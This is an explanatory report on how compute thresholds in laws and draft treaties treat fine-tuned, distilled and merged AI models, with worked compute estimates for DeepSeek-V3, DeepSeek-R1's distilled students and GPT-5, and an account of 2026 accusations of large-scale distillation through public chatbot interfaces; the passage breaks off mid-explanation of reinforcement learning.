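# Fine-tuned, distilled and merged models under treaty limits on AI training

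## How a limit on training compute decides which models it covers

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust step by step until the model predicts its training data well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold is a legal rule that covers a model once its training compute exceeds a stated amount. The European Union, California and New York have written compute thresholds into law, and researchers who want states to halt or slow the most dangerous AI work have made them central to draft treaties.

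A limit on training compute is simplest to apply to a model that one company trains from scratch in a single run. But developers make many models by training an existing model further, training a new model on an older one's answers, or merging several models. Most of the resulting model's ability can come from earlier computation, perhaps done by another company. Whether the limit covers that model depends on which computation the limit counts.

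### Why drafters count operations

Regulators care about risk, but nobody can measure a model's risk before the model exists. A developer does know roughly how much compute a training run will use, because the amount follows from the plan for the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating by this figure. A company that rents out computers can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms. The paper estimates, assuming an optimistic rental price, that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. Finally, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows.

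Lawyers like the clarity of a compute limit, and the law firm Cravath (2026) argues that a qualitative test in several parts would leave developers too unsure of their legal position. A treaty also has to deal with cheating by states, which is easier to detect when the training needs a lot of hardware. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article by researchers who think a pause is feasible, concedes that one computer training a small model may be impossible to detect. But an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's leading models.

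The standard estimate of training compute is short:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

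DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers published its details, makes a good worked case. DeepSeek (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data, so

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Whether the formula uses active or total parameters can decide whether a model is covered. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of itself. Using all 671 billion gives about 6 × 10^25 operations, which moves the model from below the European threshold to above it. If the rule counts operations, the active parameters are the right ones to use, because the larger figure includes operations that no chip performed. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that the policies of the time did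 not specify how to treat such models.

A second method estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, applies this method to each stage of training, following the guidelines to the EU's AI Act. It reports utilisation of 85.0% ± 1.2 points in continued pre-training. The margins were much wider in two later stages of reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives scores, at 35.0% ± 16.5 points and 56.3% ± 19.3 points. An inspector who had only chip records could therefore be wrong by about a half on the first of these two stages and a third on the second.

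The two methods can be checked against each other. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training. Combined with the formula, that implies about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. Heim and Koessler give a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 for Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H800s DeepSeek used, so the reported chip-hours are believable.

### The thresholds that exist

| Text | Threshold in operations | Status, October 2026 |
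|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26, and compute costing over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | 10^24 | Proposal by a private research group |

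No treaty in force appears to contain a compute threshold. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has none. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* was still calling for a prohibition in June 2026. Six American companies signed a White House accord that September, but it has no legal force, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out.

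Crossing these thresholds has very different consequences, even though the numbers look similar. The executive order asked for reports. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk" and requires evaluations, incident reports and security measures. The draft treaty forbids training above its limit. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the EU threshold but more than three times the draft treaty's limit.

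### Making models out of models

Pre-training is the first and largest training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge and varied body of data. Post-training is all the training that comes after. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2,664,000 chip-hours. Training it to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the rest of its post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2% of the pre-training figure.

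Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as mathematics problems or examples of following instructions. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier.

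In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). This takes compute both to train the student and to run the teacher to produce the training material, but the total can be far less than the student would need to reach the same ability alone. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, advised regulators to allow for reductions of up to about tenfold. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning this way, from a model in the company's R1 series. DeepSeek's tally of chip-hours covers only the official training of V3, so it excludes the teacher's training.

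Merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models into one, such as by averaging them. It takes almost no compute compared with pre-training. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor. Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves between 20% and 76% of the compute.

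Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, though its official compute count would hardly change. That is probably the high end of what fine-tuning alone can do. Pistillo and Villalobos report a general view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, with the big gains on narrow tasks. But narrow tasks would matter for a treaty aimed at weapons design or hacking.

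### What the number belongs to

Any threshold on training compute needs a unit of account, meaning the rule must specify which operations to add together. It could total the operations used for one training run, one model, a family of related models or everything a developer trains.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed standard for measuring training compute and noted that most published estimates count only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, uses a cumulative amount that includes later stages. Executive Order 14110 referred to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

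Pistillo and Villalobos explain the gap with two hypothetical models, shown here with numbers added for illustration. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a developer has pre-trained Model A with 8 × 10^25. To get a better model, the developer can train Model B from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26, which the rule would cover, or give Model A another 4 × 10^25 of training. The total is the same either way. But if the limit applies to each training run separately, the rule doesn't cover the improved Model A, because neither of its runs reaches 10^26.

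Counting the compute from every stage of a model's life fixes that case but not others, such as distillation. Suppose a teacher model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is used to train a student with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The student inherits no parameters, so there is no earlier stage to add, and only a rule that treats teacher and student as one family would cover it. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, describes a similar student that falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Fenwick doubts that distillation would avoid regulation there, because the EU act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. A treaty that relied only on a compute threshold would not have that option.

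A rule can also apply to the developer, which is a still larger unit. American bills lean towards this approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that they often combine a high compute threshold with tests of cost or revenue. A rule that applies to the company covers a teacher model and its student when the same firm develops both. It doesn't connect the two stages of training when a second firm downloads the first firm's model and continues from there. Hooker points out that developers often publish models between stages, which lets others do this.

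Adding up compute across models creates its own errors. If a rule summed everything a developer trained, a firm with a hundred modest translation models might exceed the limit without having a dangerous model. Hooker raises a similar problem about products that chain several weak models together, whose combined compute may exceed a threshold that no single model approaches.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws describe pre-training compute, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and people often far removed from the original developer fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring and reporting each version would burden all of them. These reasons are sound for a reporting law, but the second is weaker than it looks because a small increase in compute does not necessarily mean a small increase in ability.

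### Evasion and ordinary engineering

A developer may deliberately stay below a threshold. Model A's owner, for example, might split its training only to avoid the rule. Hooker found a simpler loophole in Executive Order 14110, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences. If a developer keeps the biological data under half of the total, the 10^26 threshold applies instead.

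Most developers whose models fall below the compute limit are probably not trying to evade it. DeepSeek says it designed V3 to perform well at low cost, and in the company's own tests the model came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People merge models because it is easy, and *Model Merging* counts roughly 30% of the entries on a popular leaderboard as merges. Heim and Koessler class efficiency gains as natural progress. They argue that true circumvention is hard because a developer who cuts compute without changing methods gets a worse model.

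A treaty clause against circumvention can reach a developer who splits a training run to stay under the limit, if an inspector can prove the motive. It doesn't reach a developer who found a method that needs less compute, even though the two models may be equally dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states two conditions for a training limit to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and the models that people can train below the limit must stay harmless. Ordinary engineering progress makes both conditions harder to meet. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years; at the fastest, it would take 10^25 in about seven months.

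### The first filter and the poor proxy

In the essay that framed this objection, Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beat BLOOM, with 176 billion, and the best daily leaderboard scores among small models rose from about 39% to 77% over two years.

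That evidence is a little less damaging than it sounds, because parameters are only one factor in the formula. A small model trained on enough tokens can use as much compute as a large one trained on few. Her stronger point is that better data, distillation and improved methods produce more capability per operation, which a fixed threshold can't account for. She proposed a threshold that changes with each year's models, plus an index combining several measures.

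Heim and Koessler think Hooker's account lacks nuance, but they concede much of it. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend a compute threshold as a first filter that should pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Developers' obligations should then depend on tests of the models themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a registration rule catches the wrong company, that company only has to do some extra paperwork.

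Later work supports Hooker's view. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and fine-tuning that uses little compute among the ways capable models can stay under a compute threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold might match those above it if its owner uses more compute to run it. A threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

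The first-filter argument still works fairly well as a defence of reporting laws, because regulators can examine a missed model later and reporting a harmless one is a small burden. It is harder to apply to a ban. Heim and Koessler advise setting higher thresholds for stricter requirements, but the draft treaty pairs the strictest requirement in the table with the lowest general threshold. The reason, given in Barnett's paper, is that once a dangerous model exists, states may be unable to verify that every copy is gone. Testing the model afterwards therefore comes too late, and states have to rely on the threshold for the judgement that Heim and Koessler reserved for tests.

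## DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models distilled from it

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek published it in January 2025, along with six smaller models trained on this written reasoning. None of the six contains any of R1's parameters. DeepSeek gave enough detail about the data and training for outsiders to estimate how much compute the distillation took.

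### How one model learns from another

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a good teacher model might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%, with the last 3% spread over the other tokens.

In the older form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student trains on those probabilities. Both models read the same text and predict the next token, and the training program measures how far apart their predictions are with a formula such as

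loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss and moves on to the next token. This way the student learns more than the right answer. It also learns that Sydney is a tempting mistake and that "banana" isn't. But the developer needs the teacher's full list of probabilities at every step, which usually means having a copy of the teacher.

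Training on written answers requires only text. The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest token by token. The formula reduces to −log q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. Each token carries less information, but anyone who can use the teacher through a website or a paid interface can collect the answers. If the answers include the teacher's working, the student can learn to imitate the intermediate steps too. DeepSeek trained its six students on written answers.

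### How DeepSeek made the examples

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is V3 after pre-training only. They trained it by reinforcement learning, giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it when its answer was correct. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, up from 15.6% before this training. R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the team went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand clearer examples and applied reinforcement learning again.

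A saved copy of the model from that stage then generated most of the examples used to train the smaller models. It answered each question several times, and the team kept only correct answers whose working was readable and didn't mix languages. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and came partly from data the company had already used to train V3. The final set held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Almost half were mathematics and about a quarter were code.

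The paper loosely describes this set as "generated with DeepSeek-R1". The finished R1 could not have generated it, because DeepSeek used the same examples to train that version. The students' teachers were an intermediate version of R1 and, for some of the material, V3. A lawyer could therefore argue that a clause about students of a *released* model, read strictly, does not cover these six.

DeepSeek fine-tuned four base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family, training each on the whole set two or three times. It used no reinforcement learning on the students. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes the teacher, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, from the students, which only imitated its output.

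### What the students could do

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The section on compute below explains the estimates in the last two columns.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Pre-training (FLOP) | Distillation (FLOP) |
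|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 3.3 × 10^24 | – |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^20 |
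| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | not published | – |

The paper presents it as remarkable that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could beat the best closed models. The model did so in mathematics, but it was well behind GPT-4o in science and programming. Its science score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The AIME mathematics scores are also coarser than they look, because a year's competition has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. All these figures come from DeepSeek's own tests.

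More computation at the time of use closes much of the gap in mathematics. When the 7B student answered each AIME question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 83.3%, higher than R1's score from a single attempt. R1 and the 70B student both reached 86.7% by majority vote.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a small model could learn the same skills by direct reinforcement learning, training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model this way for more than 10,000 steps. This model scored 47.0% on the AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, close to QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. The distilled model built on the same base outscored the reinforcement-learning model by 25.6 points on the AIME, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond and 17.0 on LiveCodeBench.

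Reinforcement learning also took more compute. Each step used 512 answers, so 10,000 steps needed about 5 million. Assuming these averaged 5,000 tokens, generating and learning from them would have taken about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly three to four times the compute of fine-tuning the distilled student. The team's early attempts at reinforcement learning on even smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. This is one version of the comparison, run by one company, and a better recipe for reinforcement learning might narrow the gap. Still, the result suggests that if a limit counts only each developer's own training, that count would understate what a small model can do once a strong teacher exists.

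### The compute of the transfer

The formula from the previous section gives the cost of fine-tuning the 32B student. With three passes over 4.3 billion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (3 × 4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

With two passes it is about 1.7 × 10^21. If the chips ran as fast as they did in V3's pre-training, three passes would take about 2,000 chip-hours, or $4,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Sixty-four chips could finish in a day and a half.

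Alibaba says the pre-training dataset for Qwen2.5 contained 18 trillion tokens. If the 32B model was trained on all of them, its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and distillation added 0.07% to that. Heim and Koessler's usual figure for fine-tuning is about 1% of pre-training, fourteen times as high. The table's pre-training figures are also based on 18 trillion tokens for the other Qwen models, and on 15 trillion for Llama. They leave out the extra mathematics training that the two smallest Qwen models had received.

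The teacher's pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Turning V3-Base into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, including the work on R1-Zero. At the speed of V3's pre-training that would be 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but the true figure is probably lower because chips work less efficiently when they generate text. The 32B student therefore took about as much compute to train as its teacher, even though it has a twentieth of the parameters. Distillation saved compute only on the reasoning skills, which took DeepSeek up to seventy times as much compute to develop as to pass on. The student still needed its own pre-training, which Alibaba had already done.

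Under a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, such as the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a cumulative count would cover the three largest students because their pre-training alone exceeds the threshold. It would miss the 7B and 8B students, which are the harder test for any rule about distillation.

### What the students did not get

Smaller students learned less of R1's ability, and the loss varied by task. The 7B student kept about 70% of R1's AIME score and 57% of its LiveCodeBench score. Science questions require facts as well as method, and only 10,124 of the examples came from science and engineering outside mathematics and code. A student can learn the form of an argument from a few thousand examples, but most of the facts must come from its own pre-training. The paper tested the students only on mathematics, science and programming, so their scores don't show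 how much of R1's general knowledge or writing ability they learned.

The distilled models also did not go through the last stage of R1's training, in which DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful. A student model can therefore acquire its teacher's problem-solving skill without going through all of the teacher's safety training, which is a concern for a treaty on dangerous models.

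Distillation also requires a teacher model. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Busbridge and colleagues, whose 2025 work on scaling laws for distillation the DeepSeek paper cites, found that distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute if the teacher already exists or will be used for many students. If a developer must first train a teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is generally the better use of compute.

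This should reassure a treaty's drafters that distillation by itself probably won't push the most advanced models much further if no state trains a more capable teacher. It can still spread existing abilities to many more developers. Models of this size could also score higher than the table shows, because DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on the students, though it noted that doing so could improve them substantially.

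### Claims of distillation through public interfaces

DeepSeek owned R1's teacher, but in 2026 American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling models they did not own, by sending very large numbers of questions through ordinary customer interfaces. On 12 February OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Just Security counts three American developers that made such disclosures that month.

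Anthropic later reported much larger figures. In its September report, it named seven Chinese laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It says Alibaba used Claude's answers to fine-tune three recent versions of Qwen, the family that supplied four of R1's students.

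The models distilled from R1 needed only about 800,000 examples. Zhipu's total is about four times that and Alibaba's nearly 190 times, but these totals count exchanges, which are not the same as finished training examples because some are short and a careful developer discards many answers. Even so, the R1 experiment makes it plausible that campaigns of this size could improve a model noticeably.

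DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February claims against them. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported an earlier accusation against the company in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic named SenseTime itself in September. China's government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the claims to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

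Tian has a point about the industry. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use on their own models, and objects only to taking answers without permission. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over where standard practice begins. Permission hardly matters for a treaty on dangerous capabilities, because a student model is just as capable whether or not the teacher model's owner agreed to the training.

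Outside confirmation of the accusations is partial. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese firms, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and said they had been systematically extracting capabilities from American models since 2024. That gives some support to the accusations, but the agencies belong to the accusers' own government, and Anthropic counted the exchanges itself. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies can do.

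### Recognising a student

Anthropic's evidence comes from the teacher's side, where the company running the model can see which accounts send it questions and how many. Anthropic attributed the Alibaba traffic to one coordinated effort because the accounts shared a feature. These records show that somebody collected answers, but not which model was then trained on them or whether the training worked.

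An inspector without such records would have to examine the suspected student. Its outputs may resemble the teacher's in phrasing, layout of working or mistakes, but a resemblance can have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek says in its paper that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages turned out to contain many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, and a model trained this way can sound like ChatGPT even if its developer never sent ChatGPT a question.

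To address this problem, DeepSeek ran a separate experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024. DeepSeek chose this model because it predates OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data could not have contained reasoning text from such a model.

Even a fairly accurate test of outputs would produce too many false alarms for a treaty. If a test recognised 90% of students and wrongly flagged 5% of other models, then among 1,000 models, 20 of them students, it would flag 18 students and 49 other models. These error rates are invented, but students of covered teachers will probably be a small minority of all models, so even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. An agency could use such a test to decide which developers to question. To accuse a state of a breach, it would want the training data and a record of where the data came from, like the account DeepSeek chose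 to publish.

### Rules for distilled models

The mildest option is to add the compute that generated the training examples to the student's total. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in one of its recitals, which counts the generation of synthetic data. For R1's students the addition is tiny. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create the examples, which comes to at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.2% of the 32B student's pre-training compute. This doesn't push any of the six models past 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. The rule leaves out the compute used to build the teacher.

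Pistillo and Villalobos propose a much stronger rule, which would cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student itself used. New York's RAISE Act also has a distillation clause. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would not cover R1's students, because R1 is below the threshold too. At 10^24, it would cover all six, including the 7B and 8B models that a cumulative count misses. It would also cover the 1.5B model, which scores barely above chance on the science questions, so a treaty that forbids covered models would ban a model that is probably harmless.

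The rule is meant to prevent a form of evasion that Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate with an "Incognito" model. A developer trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it off the market, and sells only a student below the threshold. The rule covers the student, but the regulator can apply it only if it knows the teacher exists. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that this depends on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for models that companies keep to themselves. A developer who wants to avoid detection may be willing to pay for the teacher, even though Busbridge and colleagues found that training one for a single student is usually poor value.

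If a treaty bans training above a limit, a hidden teacher trained above that limit is already a violation. Teacher status would matter more for models distilled from lawful teachers, such as models that a state trained before the treaty began or that a country outside the treaty still offers to customers.

It is also unclear how many generations of distilled models the status should cover. Tom's Hardware repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the early training data for Inkling, a Thinking Machines model, included output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic says that Moonshot distilled Claude. If both claims are true and Claude's answers went into that version of Kimi, Inkling was trained indirectly on Claude's output, perhaps without Thinking Machines' knowledge. A developer can avoid a status that ends after one generation by inserting an intermediate model, but a status that never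 ends will eventually cover a large share of all models.

Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest a less strict alternative, which is to lower the threshold about tenfold for any model made by distillation or similar methods. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would become 10^25 for students, and the EU's 10^25 would become 10^24. Because this rule still depends on the student's own compute, the smallest models can remain exempt. The EU's lowered threshold would cover the 14B, 32B and 70B students but not the three smaller ones. Under a treaty with a general limit of 10^24, the students' limit would be 10^23, and all six would exceed it.

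The evidence for the factor of ten is mixed. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA used a fiftieth of its teacher's. In a third comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of only 2.5. Some of the other examples compare parameter counts, and Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a tenth of the compute. That assumption can fail badly: R1's 32B student has a twentieth of R1's parameters but took about the same training compute. Ten is a reasonable round number for a first draft of a law, but a treaty would need a way to revise it.

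At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24, so the authors thought either of their rules would be manageable. They add that distillation is cheap enough that those numbers could grow quickly. A team of six made Orca, for example.

Chatbot text on the web complicates all these rules, some more than others. The compute used to generate training data couldn't be added exactly, because nobody knows which model wrote a given page, but the error would be small. If 1% of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens had come from a chatbot with 100 billion active parameters, generating them would have taken about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train V3.

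Teacher status works much worse because, taken literally, it would make V3 a student of OpenAI's models, along with almost every other model whose developer has collected web pages since ChatGPT appeared. The tenfold rule would apply to the same models, but at worst it would give every new model the lower threshold, and small models would remain unrestricted.

Exempting developers whose training data contains only a small share of another model's output would fail, as the models distilled from R1 show. The 4.3 billion tokens used to train them to reason were about 0.02% of the text that the Qwen models had already trained on. An exemption for anything under 1% would let them all through, yet it would catch a developer whose web crawl happened to contain 2% chatbot text. The R1 examples were so effective because DeepSeek selected them for correct answers and complete working, and trained the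 models on them separately at the end.

A better trigger is how the developer got the data. A model counts as a student if its developer queried a covered model in order to train on the answers, or acquired a dataset made that way, but not if the developer merely crawled the web. Inspectors could check this only against the developer's own data records. The treaty would also have to specify whether a model counts as a student when its developer uses a million of the teacher's answers that someone else posted online.

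## GPT-5 and capability gained after pre-training

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It outperformed GPT-4.5, its previous large model, at programming, search and many other useful tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably used less compute to train the newer model. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If Epoch AI is right, a compute threshold could cover GPT-4.5 but miss the more capable GPT-5.

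### How firm the estimate is

Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4.5's compute in two ways, and the results disagree. The first starts from hardware. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chips reached 40% of that, which is an assumption, the two low figures give

C ≈ 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

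where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The two high figures give 5.6 × 10^26. The second method works backwards from test scores, and with it Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. On models whose compute is known, this method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The hardware evidence is more direct, but it isn't certain that GPT-4.5 crossed 10^26, the threshold in California's law.

GPT-5's training compute is harder still to estimate. Epoch AI gives no figure for it, and the method based on test scores doesn't work for reasoning models. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one pre-trained model, GPT-4o, though OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed this. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI could have used as much compute again on post-training and GPT-5 would still total only 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well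 below the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. That total would be above the European threshold of 10^25 and below California's.

The comparison covers only the final training run of each model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 counting experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Then developers learned to train models to reason at length, and Epoch AI estimates that this let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get an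 equally good model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. But reasoning training needs many experiments, which run more slowly on a large model, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could in the time it had. Epoch AI is guessing at the company's reasons from outside, though its guesses fit what is known about the method.

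### How a model learns from its own attempts

Developers usually teach reasoning as DeepSeek did with R1, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and programming as typical subjects. Other developers also use DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

The model receives a problem and writes several separate attempts. A checking program gives each a score, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

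advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

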